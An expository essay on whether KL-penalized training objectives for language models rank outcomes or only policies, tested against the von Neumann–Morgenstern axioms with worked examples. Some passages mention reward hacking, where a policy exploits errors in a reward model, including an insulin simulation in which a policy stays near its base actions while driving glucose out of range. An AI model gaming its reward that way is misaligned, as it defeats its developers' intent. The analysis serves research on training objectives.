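# Whether KL penalties express preferences over outcomes or only over policies

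## What a KL penalty is and what the expected-utility axioms say

A KL penalty is a term that developers subtract from an AI system's reward during training, so that the system scores lower the further its behaviour moves from that of an earlier version. KL stands for Kullback and Leibler, whose divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty became a standard part of training language models on human judgements and is still used to train many of them.

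From the standpoint of decision theory, the study of rational choice, the KL penalty is an odd part of an objective. A reward depends on the result, such as whether an answer is correct or offensive, while the KL penalty depends on the whole probability distribution from which the system draws its answer. In the classical theory of rational preference, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, an agent values a gamble by averaging the values of its possible results. It is unclear whether an agent that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty fits that description. If it does not, its objective may express a preference about how it behaves but not about the results of its behaviour.

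### Policies, rewards and the penalty

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. A reward, written r, is a number that scores what the policy produces. An outcome is what results in the world, described without mentioning how likely the agent was to choose it. For example, "the user received a correct proof" describes an outcome, but "the user received a correct proof that the model had a 70% chance of writing" does not, because the 70% describes the policy.

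The penalty needs a point of comparison, the base policy π0. In language-model training this is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The KL divergence of π from π0 is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π0(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible actions x. In words: draw an action from π, take the logarithm of how much likelier π makes it than π0 does, and average over many draws. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is infinite if π gives any probability to an action that π0 rules out. It is also lopsided: because the average runs under π, exchanging the two policies generally changes the number.

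Putting reward and penalty together gives the penalized objective,

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where E[r] is the expected reward under π and β, the penalty weight, is a rate of exchange between reward and divergence. At β = 0.5, a policy one nat away from the base has to earn half a unit more expected reward than the base policy to break even. A large β holds the policy close to π0, and a small one lets it chase reward more aggressively. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so training programs estimate the divergence from samples. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains, they often compare the log-probabilities that the two models give to each token (a word or fragment of a word) and charge the difference token by token, while the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the reply.

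The best-known use of a KL penalty is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. The reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained only to maximize its score may learn to exploit them, which is called reward hacking. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty counters this by keeping the policy near the region where the reward model was trained and where the language is known to be reasonable.

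Another reason for the penalty is that it prevents what Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) called distribution collapse, which would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, they pointed out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They argued that nobody would want a model that could produce only one text, even with a perfect reward. Researchers had already seen milder forms of collapse, as lost fluency and diversity, in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. The penalty prevents the collapse, but the policy must almost always give up some reward to stay near π0.

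### How far current training keeps the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models now leave the penalty out. These models write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and their training often rewards results that a program can check, such as the final number in a mathematics problem. An influential example is *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It is based on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each question, scores each against the group's average, and normally includes a KL penalty. The DAPO team considered staying close to the initial model part of the goal in RLHF, but they removed the penalty because they reasoned that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its initial distribution anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. They supported this choice more by argument than by evidence,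 since their breakdown of how five other changes raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 30 to 50 does not include removing the penalty.

Later teams removed the KL penalty for other reasons. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, called the removal common practice and reported that it led to neither over-optimization nor unstable training. The *GLM-5* (2026) team dropped the term from the reasoning stage to speed up improvement. The *Aryabhata 2* (2026) team, which trained a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because the penalty requires a second model in memory and their two graphics processors could not hold both. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) described five training runs on an NVIDIA model, all without a KL term. The rewards in those runs included a score for tool use, with deductions for prohibited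 actions, so the omission is not confined to mathematics.

Other recent training recipes keep the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses a KL penalty towards a reference policy in a single training stage that mixes reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences. It reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Cursor's coding agent with KL regularization, but doesn't make clear which policy serves as the base. In experiments for *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO trained stably with a penalty weight of 0.04. Without the penalty, it collapsed when the reward was sparse and came only at the end, and its error grew as training went on. The penalty tied the policy to the recent copy of itself that had generated the training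 data, so these experiments are evidence that a KL term steadies learning, but they provide little evidence about the value of staying near an original model.

Whether developers use a KL penalty seems to depend on how far they trust the reward. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) described training without the penalty (β = 0) as common for tasks with checkable answers. They considered the penalty mainly of interest for tasks without such answers, where reward hacking is a danger, but noted that some large-scale recipes also use it heavily. In their experiments with models of about three billion parameters, lower values of β gave better and more stable results on a mathematics test. However, they measured divergence from a sharpened version of the original model, so the result does not carry over directly to the ordinary penalty.

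Training without the penalty can still restrain the policy in other ways. DAPO, for example, clips its updates, which limits how much the policy gains from moving away from its immediate predecessor in one step, but clipping does not measure the total distance from where training began. KL divergence can also be the training objective itself. GLM-5's last training stage scores each token by the log-ratio between the probability that a teacher model gives it and the probability that the current model gives it. The average of this score over the current model's own output is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher, and the stage uses no task reward.

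All of this comes from published recipes, and the DAPO team complained in 2025 that reports on the leading reasoning models concealed key training details. On the public record, J fairly describes RLHF and several mixed recipes. For much reasoning training, it applies only in the limiting case β = 0, where J is just expected reward and the puzzle about preferences disappears. Where developers do use the penalty, its form does not depend on the kind of task. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) writes the same J for human-preference rewards and checkable ones, changing only the source of r.

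### The four axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory concerns preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 30% chance of a prize and a 70% chance of nothing. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery too, and one can mix two lotteries by tossing a coin, fair or biased, to decide which of them to run. The theory places four conditions on the agent's preferences:

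1. Completeness. Given any two lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity. An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Continuity. If the agent ranks X above Y and Y above Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y.
4. Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a mixture of X with any third lottery Z to a mixture of Y with the same Z in the same proportion.

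Completeness and transitivity together mean that the agent can rank all lotteries, with ties allowed. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that any chance of them, however small, would outweigh everything else. Independence matters most in what follows, and a simple example shows its appeal. Suppose someone who prefers tea to coffee must choose one of them before a coin toss. On heads they get the drink they chose, and on tails they get a glass of water. They should still choose tea, because their choice only makes a difference on heads, where the options are the same as before.

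The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, a number for each outcome, such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. The theorem concerns only the pattern of the preferences, however they are produced, so the agent need not calculate anything. Coherence arguments address the separate question of whether a rational agent must obey the axioms. They aim to show that an agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility will follow strategies that are worse by its own preferences.

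Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, so it is linear in the probabilities. Shifting one percentage point of probability from a worse outcome to a better one adds the same amount of value whether the better outcome starts at 10% or at 98%. A fifty-fifty mixture of two lotteries is worth the average of the two, and no mixture of them can be worth more than the better lottery.

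### A two-option example

Take an agent with two options. Option A earns a reward of 1 and option B a reward of 0. Each leads to its own outcome with certainty, so that the agent's policy is the only source of randomness. The base policy picks each option half the time, and β = 1. A policy here is a single number, the probability of picking A, and J follows from the definitions above:

| Probability of A | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | J |
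|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.532 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

The best policy picks A with probability 0.731, as derived under the Bayesian reading of the objective. This probability depends strongly on the penalty weight β. It is about 0.525 at β = 10 and more than 0.9999 at β = 0.1. Without a penalty, the best policy would always pick A.

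Expected reward increases linearly down the table, as an expected utility should. J rises and then falls, so choosing A for certain scores lower than tossing a fair coin between A and B, even though A has the higher reward. One interpretation is that J ranks policies without any underlying ranking of outcomes. Another is that the conflict comes from how the objective is written, and that a better description of the outcomes, the reward or the agent's choices would restore an ordinary utility function.

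To decide between these views, we first need to know which distribution the penalty measures, since two different policies can produce the same distribution of outcomes. We can then test J against each axiom. If an axiom fails, we might still defend the outcome reading by rewriting the penalty as part of an ordinary reward, by adopting the Bayesian reading, on which training updates the base policy in light of the reward, or by applying the axioms only to randomness in the environment and not to the agent's own choice to randomize. The next questions are whether such an agent would change its plans midway, whether it would fall for a money pump (a sequence of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own standards), and whether it would keep the penalty if it could rewrite its own objective. The last question is a practical one about how much a limit on the policy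 limits what happens in the world.

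## Finding out which distribution the penalty measures

The formula for J doesn't specify whether the sum in the KL divergence runs over actions or outcomes. In the two-option example this makes no difference, because the choice of option fixes the outcome. The two distributions differ when several actions have the same result, or when one action has several possible results. A penalty on the outcome distribution could still express a preference about what happens in the world, but a penalty on the action distribution can be different for policies whose effects are identical.

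### Actions, sequences, visits and outcomes

An action-level penalty compares π with π0 at every state (a situation in which the agent has to choose) that π reaches. It takes the divergence between the two policies' probabilities for the next action, then adds up or averages the results. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) used this form in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* to train simulated walking bodies and agents in mazes. They included a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes each step count a little less than the one before. If π0 is uniform, the penalty is equivalent, up to a constant, to an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over actions. For a language model the actions are tokens, so the penalty is called "token-level".

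A sequence-level penalty compares the probabilities of whole trajectories, meaning complete records of states and actions. For a language model, a trajectory is a complete reply, and Korbak and colleagues accordingly treat the model as one distribution over whole texts. The two levels are closely related. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models is a sum over tokens. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the result as

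KL(sequences) = E[ Σ KL( π(·|earlier tokens) ‖ π0(·|earlier tokens) ) ],

where the average runs over replies drawn from π. The equation also holds in a random environment, because the environment's own probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancel. It does require that every step count equally, and Young, Wells, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, state it for γ = 1. With a smaller γ, a late departure from the base policy costs less than an early one, and the sum no longer equals the sequence-level divergence.

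An occupancy-level penalty compares the two policies' occupancy measures, which give the discounted share of time each policy spends in each state taking each action. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, analyse both action and occupancy penalties, and name Relative Entropy Policy Search (2010) as a method that uses occupancy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend occupancy penalties as a defence against reward hacking. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

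Finally, an outcome-level penalty compares only the distributions of results, regardless of how the agent produced them. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) come close to this by replacing the usual bonus for spreading probability over actions with one for spreading it over the states the agent reaches next.

Much of this distinction disappears in ordinary chatbot training. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the model receives a prompt and gives one reply, so the whole reply is a single action. Action-level and occupancy-level penalties therefore agree. They expected the two to diverge once developers trained language models over several turns of conversation or with tools. Developers now do this routinely, and at least one, Cursor, trains its coding agent with a KL term.

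*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective for policies that depend only on the current state. It proves that, in a given environment, two such policies have the same occupancy measure exactly when they produce the same probability distribution over trajectories. Penalties on actions, sequences and occupancy may give a policy different values, but none can distinguish two policies that produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities. Information is lost only in the step from trajectories to outcomes, because many trajectories can end in the same outcome.

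### Whether the training code applies the stated penalty

The formula in a technical report may not be the penalty that shaped the model. A training program has to estimate the divergence and also compute its gradient, which gives the direction to adjust the model's parameters. Tang and Munos showed that several popular ways of doing this give the wrong gradient, and traced the errors to open-source libraries such as TRL and Open Instruct and to the published pseudocode of GRPO. If a program differentiates the log-ratio of each sample, the gradient averages to zero and the penalty has no effect. Another popular estimator adds a correction to reduce noise, but differentiating it penalizes KL(π0‖π), with the two policies exchanged.

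Exchanging the two policies in the KL penalty changes which policy is best. In the two-option example, the difference is small at β = 1, where the agent picks A with probability 0.731 under the stated penalty and 0.707 under the exchanged one. At β = 0.1, the agent picks B about 0.005% of the time under the stated penalty and 4.8% of the time under the exchanged one, roughly a thousand times as often.

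Another error comes from treating each token separately. A token affects which tokens can follow, and so how far the rest of the reply will diverge from the base policy. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the gradient of the sequence-level penalty weights each token by its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, whereas the token-level gradient uses only that token's log-ratio. Tang and Munos therefore call the token-level gradient partial at best, even when the estimate for each token is correct.

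The two levels can also have different target policies. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes both. The response-level target multiplies the reference probability of each whole reply by exp(reward/β). The token-level target multiplies the reference probability of each next token by exp(advantage/β), where the advantage is how much better than average the reply is expected to be after that token.

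Suppose the reference policy chooses equally between two opening tokens. The first always leads to a reward of 0.5. The second leads to another even choice by the model, between rewards of 1 and 0. Both openings have the same expected reward, so the token-level target keeps them at 50% each. With β = 1, the response-level target gives the second opening 53%, because the model can later favour the better continuation. Knowing what a system was trained to prefer requires checking the loss function in the code as well as the objective in the paper.

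### Two buttons with the same result

Suppose that the agent from the two-option example now has three buttons. Buttons 1 and 2 both bring about outcome A, with a reward of 1, and button 3 brings about outcome B, with a reward of 0. The base policy presses them with probabilities (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), so it still produces A half the time. With β = 1 and a penalty on the distribution over buttons, some policies score as follows:

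| Probabilities of buttons 1, 2, 3 | Probability of A | KL divergence (nats) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.388 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.805 | −0.305 |
| 0.146, 0.585, 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 0.731, 0, 0.269 | 0.731 | 1.288 | −0.556 |

The policies in the first three rows produce the same lottery over outcomes, an even chance of A or B, and earn the same expected reward. Yet the policy that never presses button 2 incurs a penalty of 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = 0.805 nats and scores far below the base policy. No preference over outcomes could produce this ranking, whether or not it obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because any such preference must be indifferent between a lottery and itself. The policies in the last two rows also share a lottery, one with a higher chance of A than the base policy gives, but one policy has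 the best score in the table and the other has the worst because they press different buttons.

If the choice of button counts as part of the outcome, there are three outcomes, and the penalty applies to outcomes and passes the present check. This description is reasonable for some systems, since the exact wording of a reply can matter to the person who reads it. But it leaves the agent in the table with a preference for mixtures, which conflicts with the independence axiom. An agent that liked button 2 better than button 1 would do best to use only button 2 whenever it wanted A. This agent scores highest when it presses the two in the ratio 1 to 4, as the base policy does, and lower when it uses either one alone.

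Baram and colleagues studied the same problem with an entropy bonus, where the base policy is uniform. In their example, two of three actions lead to the same state. Choosing evenly among the actions takes the agent to that state two thirds of the time, although the bonus was meant to encourage it to explore all states. For environments without randomness, they sum the probabilities of all actions with the same result before taking the logarithm, which is equivalent to merging the duplicates into one action. Without this correction, duplicates change the best policy even when the agent has rewards to pursue. In the original two-option example, the best policy chose A 73.1% of the time. Adding a second A-button and keeping the base policy uniform raises this to 84.5%, although nothing about A or B has changed.

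### The cheapest way to produce a lottery

The table includes policies that an agent maximizing J would never choose. To get a given chance of A, the agent can pick the combination of buttons with the lowest penalty, and its choices then look much more like a ranking of outcomes.

The argument uses the chain rule for KL divergence. Suppose that each action a leads to exactly one outcome o. Write P for the outcome lottery that π produces and P0 for the one that π0 produces. Choosing an action from π is the same as drawing an outcome from P and then drawing one of the actions that lead to it, with probability π(a|o). The logarithm of π(a)/π0(a) splits accordingly, and averaging gives

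KL(π‖π0) = KL(P‖P0) + E[ KL( π(·|o) ‖ π0(·|o) ) ],

where the average on the right runs over outcomes drawn from P. The last term measures how differently the two policies choose among equivalent actions. It is never negative, and the agent can make it zero by choosing among them in the same proportions as the base policy. The cheapest policy that produces the lottery P therefore costs exactly KL(P‖P0).

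In the button example, the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5) produces the same outcome lottery as the base policy, so its entire penalty of 0.805 nats comes from how it divides probability between buttons 1 and 2. The best policy overall, (0.146, 0.585, 0.269), keeps the base policy's 1 to 4 ratio between those buttons. Its penalty is 0.111 nats, the same as the best policy's penalty when there were only two options.

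If the reward also depends only on the outcome, maximizing J over policies comes to the same thing as maximizing

E[r] − β · KL(P‖P0)

over outcome lotteries. The agent acts as if it ranked outcome lotteries by this formula. The ranking is still not that of an expected-utility maximizer, because the KL term is not linear in the probabilities, but it is a ranking of what happens and not of how the agent brings it about.

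*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) applies this result to language-model agents. A harness is the set of prompts, tools and control programs through which a model acts, and many different strings can make it execute the same operation, such as a particular database query. The paper shows that training over strings reduces exactly to choosing among operations, with a KL penalty on the operations, if all strings for one operation have the same reward, discount and effect on what happens next. The reduction fails if the reward depends on the wording or the discount depends on the string's length. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same step in a proof about reward hacking. The proof constructs a policy that changes each trajectory's probability only according to its total reward, so the divergence between the trajectory distributions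 equals the divergence between the reward distributions.

The result holds for the optimal policy, but trained models can be far from optimal. Mu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on small web tasks, then reversed the order of the fields in the page description. The contents, available actions, rewards and base policy stayed the same, and so did every optimal decision. But the model's most probable action changed in about half of the states, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. A model like this does not act on a stable ranking of outcome lotteries once the format differs from the one it was trained on, so the reduction describes the training objective better than it describes the trained model.

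### What randomness in the environment changes

Text generation suits the reduction because the actions fully determine the text. Kwa and colleagues model it as an environment in which each token is appended to the text and the reward depends only on the finished string. An agent that runs programs, searches the web or talks to a person, however, gets results that its actions do not fully determine.

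With randomness, the chain rule still applies, but π(a|o) now means the probability that the agent took action a, given that outcome o occurred. The agent can't set this probability freely. It follows from π and from the way the environment responds, so in general the agent cannot make the last term zero. Since that term is never negative, what remains is the data-processing inequality:

KL(P‖P0) ≤ KL(π‖π0).

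If two distributions over actions pass through the same environment, random or not, the resulting distributions over outcomes are no further apart than the distributions over actions. A small penalty on actions therefore implies a small divergence in outcomes. The converse is false, since the penalty in the button example was 0.805 nats even though the outcomes did not diverge.

For an agent that takes many steps, the right-hand side has to be the sum over all steps, not the average per step. This explains how the insulin policy could stay close in its actions but end up far away in its results. Let D be the discounted average of the action-level divergence per step. The chain rule and the data-processing inequality together imply that the KL divergence between occupancy measures lies between D and D/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the upper bound is 100D.

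Randomness also makes the agent's ranking of lotteries depend on the environment. Return to two buttons, one for A and one for B, with an even base policy and β = 1. Compare an environment where the buttons always work with one where each button gives the other outcome a quarter of the time. In both, the base policy produces A half the time and has J = 0.5. Now consider the lottery that gives A with probability 0.7:

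| Environment | Probability of pressing A needed | KL divergence (nats) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons always work | 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.618 |
| Buttons fail a quarter of the time | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.332 |

The agent ranks the 70% lottery above the even lottery when the buttons are reliable, but below it when they are unreliable. The reward, penalty weight, base policy and both outcome lotteries are the same in the two cases, so the reversal comes entirely from how the buttons work. The divergence between the outcome lotteries is 0.082 nats in both environments, and the extra 0.286 nats come from the additional control that the unreliable buttons require.

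A defender of the outcome reading might compare this to a change in price. A shopper who buys less coffee when its price rises still likes coffee as much as before. Galashov and colleagues mention a tradition that similarly treats a KL term as an agent's cost of processing information. On this view, J combines an ordinary preference over outcomes, given by the reward, with a cost of control, and only the cost varies with the environment.

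The comparison works if the penalty measures something that really happens, such as time or energy spent, because that could then count as part of the outcome. It is less convincing for a trained language model, which spends no more energy choosing an unusual word than a common one. The KL term exists only as a number in the training objective. For such a model, J as a whole does not express a fixed preference over outcome lotteries, even though its reward term does.

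Without randomness, the environment matters only through the base lottery P0, but P0 can still change a good deal in practice. Mu and colleagues note that an operation's base probability is the sum of the base probabilities of all strings that trigger it, so a new format for prompts or commands can change what the penalty pulls the agent towards. If the environment is random, two environments with the same P0 can still give different rankings.

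### A procedure for classifying an objective

The classification has to start from the objective, because behaviour alone cannot settle it. Mu and colleagues prove that different combinations of base policy, reward and environment can have the same optimal policy. Given the objective and the code that implements it, one can proceed as follows:

1. Decide what counts as an outcome, and in particular whether the wording or the route belongs to it.
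2. Find the distribution over which the KL divergence runs. Check in the loss function which policy comes first, whether the code adds up or averages over steps, and whether it discounts later ones.
3. Look for different actions, or sequences of actions, that have the same effect. If there are none and the environment is not random, the penalty already applies to outcomes, and one can go straight to the axioms.
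4. If there are such duplicates, compare two policies that produce the same outcome lottery. If J differs between them, J ranks policies and not outcome lotteries.
5. Ask whether the reward depends only on the outcome and whether each sequence of actions has exactly one result. If both hold and the penalty is an undiscounted sum over steps, the optimal agent acts as if it ranked outcome lotteries by expected reward minus β · KL(P‖P0).
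6. If the environment is random, change how actions lead to outcomes while keeping the lotteries under comparison the same. If their order changes, the ranking belongs to the agent and its environment together.

For a chatbot with a sequence-level penalty, the answer depends on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome is the text, the penalty applies to outcomes directly. If the outcome is whether the user ends up with a correct proof, many texts lead to the same result, so J ranks policies. Even then, the optimal policy acts on a ranking of outcome lotteries as long as the text alone determines the reward and the result. A coding agent whose tools sometimes fail does not meet that condition, and its ranking can change with how reliable the tools are.

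## Testing the objective against the axioms one by one

When the penalty applies to outcomes, J gives every lottery over outcomes a score, and an agent that maximizes J prefers whichever lottery scores higher. In the two-option example, a policy and a lottery are the same thing. The numbers below use the even base policy and β = 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Completeness, transitivity and continuity

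J satisfies completeness and transitivity because it ranks lotteries by number. Any two numbers can be compared, and if a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then a ≥ c. J is −∞ for any lottery that gives some probability to an outcome the base policy rules out, but both axioms still hold because all such lotteries tie for last place.

Whether the objective satisfies continuity depends on the base policy. If there are finitely many outcomes and the base policy gives each of them a positive probability, the penalty cannot become infinite. *IncentRL* (2026), which analyses a KL cost on outcomes, gives its upper limit as log(1/q), where q is the lowest probability that the reference distribution gives to any outcome. In the two-option example the limit is log 2, or 0.693 nats, and the agent reaches it by choosing either option for certain. As one lottery gradually replaces another in a mixture, J changes continuously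 and takes every value in between. The even lottery scores 0.5, A for certain 0.307 and B for certain −0.693, so some mixture of the even lottery with B must score exactly 0.307, and it is the one that gives A with probability 0.352. The axiom therefore holds, although it is strange that the agent is indifferent between a 35% chance of the better outcome and getting that outcome for certain.

Now suppose there is an outcome C that the base policy never produces. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, since C for certain scores −∞. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B, but no such mixture exists, because any chance of C, however small, brings J down to −∞, and a mixture with no chance of C is just A. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) uses the same argument to show that an "infinitely bad" outcome violates continuity. That paper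 had critically unsafe outcomes in mind, but under J any outcome with zero base probability is infinitely bad, however high its reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers the case where the missing outcome is success. If the reference model never solves a problem, no policy with a finite penalty solves it either, and the best policy is the reference model itself.

An agent that violates only continuity still comes close to maximizing expected utility. Hausner proved in 1954 that it maximizes several expected utilities in order of priority, such as the probability of staying safe first and the reward second. Such an agent still prefers a small risk of disaster to a large one. J assigns −∞ to both a one-in-a-million chance of C and the certainty of C, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It also assigns the same score to an even chance of A or C as to an even chance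 of B or C, although the agent prefers A to B, so J violates independence as well as continuity.

For language models, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the base model gives every finite sequence of tokens a positive probability. Ordinary models satisfy this, because the function that turns their scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. If replies can have any length, however, this assumption is not quite enough for continuity. Suppose the base model stops after each token with probability one half, so that it produces a reply of length n with probability 1/2ⁿ. A policy that produces length n with probability proportional to 1/n² then has an infinite divergence from the base model. Setting a maximum length avoids this problem by making the set of replies finite.

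Even when the KL penalty is finite, it can be very large. If the base model gives each token of a 500-token reply a probability of one half, a policy that always produces that reply incurs a KL penalty of 347 nats. At β = 0.1, this subtracts nearly 35 units of reward from the objective. Continuity holds, but the agent will almost never produce one particular long text with certainty.

### Independence

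To test independence, suppose the agent names A or B before a fair coin toss. On heads it gets the option it named, and on tails it gets A. Naming A guarantees A, which scores 0.307, while naming B gives an even chance of A or B, which scores 0.5. The agent therefore violates independence, because it prefers A to B when it compares them directly but names B when tails already gives it A.

This violates the independence axiom. The test treats the coin's randomness like the agent's own, as the classical theory does. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, finds the same conflict between independence and the entropy bonus, and proposes applying the axiom only to the environment's randomness.

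No formula that is linear in the probabilities ranks the lotteries in the same order as J. Under J, A for certain ties with the lottery that gives A with probability 0.352. For an expected-utility maximizer, every mixture of two tied lotteries ties with both of them, but the even mixture of these two, which gives A with probability 0.676, scores 0.613, about twice as much as either. This violates a condition economists call betweenness, which is weaker than independence. Some alternatives to expected utility give up independence but keep betweenness. J does not fit those either, because any strict preference for randomizing violates betweenness, as *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) points out.

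The agent also chooses the even lottery over A for certain, even though A for certain stochastically dominates it in reward. This means that A for certain gives at least as good a chance of reaching any level of reward, and a better chance of reaching some. Even if reward is only part of how the agent values an outcome, J ranks A for certain above B for certain, so the agent also chooses a dominated lottery when we grade the outcomes by J.

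With an uneven base policy, the two ways of grading outcomes can rank them differently. If the base policy picks A only 10% of the time, choosing A for certain scores −1.303 and choosing B for certain scores −0.105, so the agent would choose B if it had to commit to one. Its best policy is a mix that picks A 23.2% of the time and scores 0.159.

How much this matters in practice depends on the penalty weight. With the even base policy, the best mixture beats A for certain by

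β · log(1 + exp(−1/β)),

which is 0.313 at β = 1 but only 0.0000045 at β = 0.1. The violation never disappears while β is above zero, since a small enough share of B always improves on A alone. Its size depends on the difference in reward relative to β. At β = 0.1, an agent choosing between rewards of 1 and 0 behaves almost exactly like an expected-utility maximizer. An agent choosing between two good replies whose rewards differ by 0.1 still mixes them at 73% and 27%.

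### Curved indifference and local utility

The violation comes from the shape of J. Splitting the logarithm in the KL divergence gives

J = Σ π(x) · [ r(x) + β log π0(x) ] − β Σ π(x) · log π(x).

The first sum is linear in the probabilities, like an expected utility. The second part is β times the lottery's entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly. Entropy is strictly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different lotteries always has more entropy than the two have on average, so J is strictly concave too. An even mixture of A and B scores β · log 2 more than the average of their separate scores. In the coin example, where β = 1, the average is −0.193 and the bonus is 0.693, which gives 0.5. The base policy appears only in the linear part, so it affects which outcomes the agent favours but not the bonus for mixing, which depends on β alone.

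Lotteries over three outcomes can be drawn as points in a triangle, with curves joining those that the agent finds equally good. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, uses such diagrams to show that expected utility always produces parallel straight lines. Suppose the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the base policy gives each outcome equal probability. The middle outcome for certain, an even chance of the best or the worst, and an equal chance of all three have the same expected reward, 0.5, and lie on one straight line. An agent that cared only about expected reward would be indifferent among them, but under J they score −0.599, 0.095 and 0.5. The indifference curves for J bend, and near the lottery that scores highest, which gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, they form closed loops around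 it.

A small enough piece of a smooth curve looks straight, and Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, built a theory on this fact. If a ranking of lotteries is smooth, then at each lottery there is a local utility function. The agent judges small shifts of probability as if it were maximizing the expectation of that function. To find it for J, take the derivative of J with respect to the probability of each outcome:

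U(x) = r(x) − β · ( log( π(x) / π0(x) ) + 1 ).

In the two-option example this gives:

| Probability of A | Local utility of A | Local utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.731 | −0.380 | −0.380 |
| 0.9 | −0.588 | 0.609 |

At the even lottery, A's local utility is 1 higher than B's, so moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises J by about 0.01. When A's probability is 0.9, B has the higher local utility, and moving a point back to B raises J by about 0.012. At the best policy the two local utilities are equal, because otherwise the agent could raise J by shifting probability towards the outcome with the higher one. Both equal 0.620 − β, where 0.620 is the highest J the agent can reach.

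An expected-utility maximizer has the same local utility function at every lottery. This agent's local utility function changes with the probabilities, so no single column of the table could serve as its utility function. Offering it small trades at its best policy would suggest that it hardly cares whether it gets A or B, while offering the same trades at the even lottery would reveal a clear preference for A.

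Local utility also explains why the agent accepts dominated lotteries. Machina proved that a smooth ranking respects dominance only if every local utility function gives better outcomes higher utility. J fails this condition wherever A has a probability above 0.731. The method does not extend to lotteries that leave out an outcome the base policy allows, because the logarithm makes the missing outcome's local utility infinite. The infinite value still correctly indicates that an agent that chooses A for certain can always gain by moving a little probability to B. Moving 1% lowers the expected reward by 0.01 and the penalty by 0.056.

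In Machina's view, giving up independence only changes the form of the function the agent maximizes, whereas giving up completeness or transitivity would break fundamentally with the traditional theory. By that standard, J still expresses preferences.

### Agents that randomize on purpose

Economists have studied such agents since the 1980s, because people often choose differently when they face the same options again. Economists had usually attributed this to changing tastes or mistakes, but Machina (1985), in *Stochastic Choice Functions Generated from Deterministic Preferences over Lotteries*, suggested that it might be deliberate. Someone who prefers a mixture of two options to either one alone has a reason to choose each some of the time. Economists call such preferences convex, and the concavity of J produces them.

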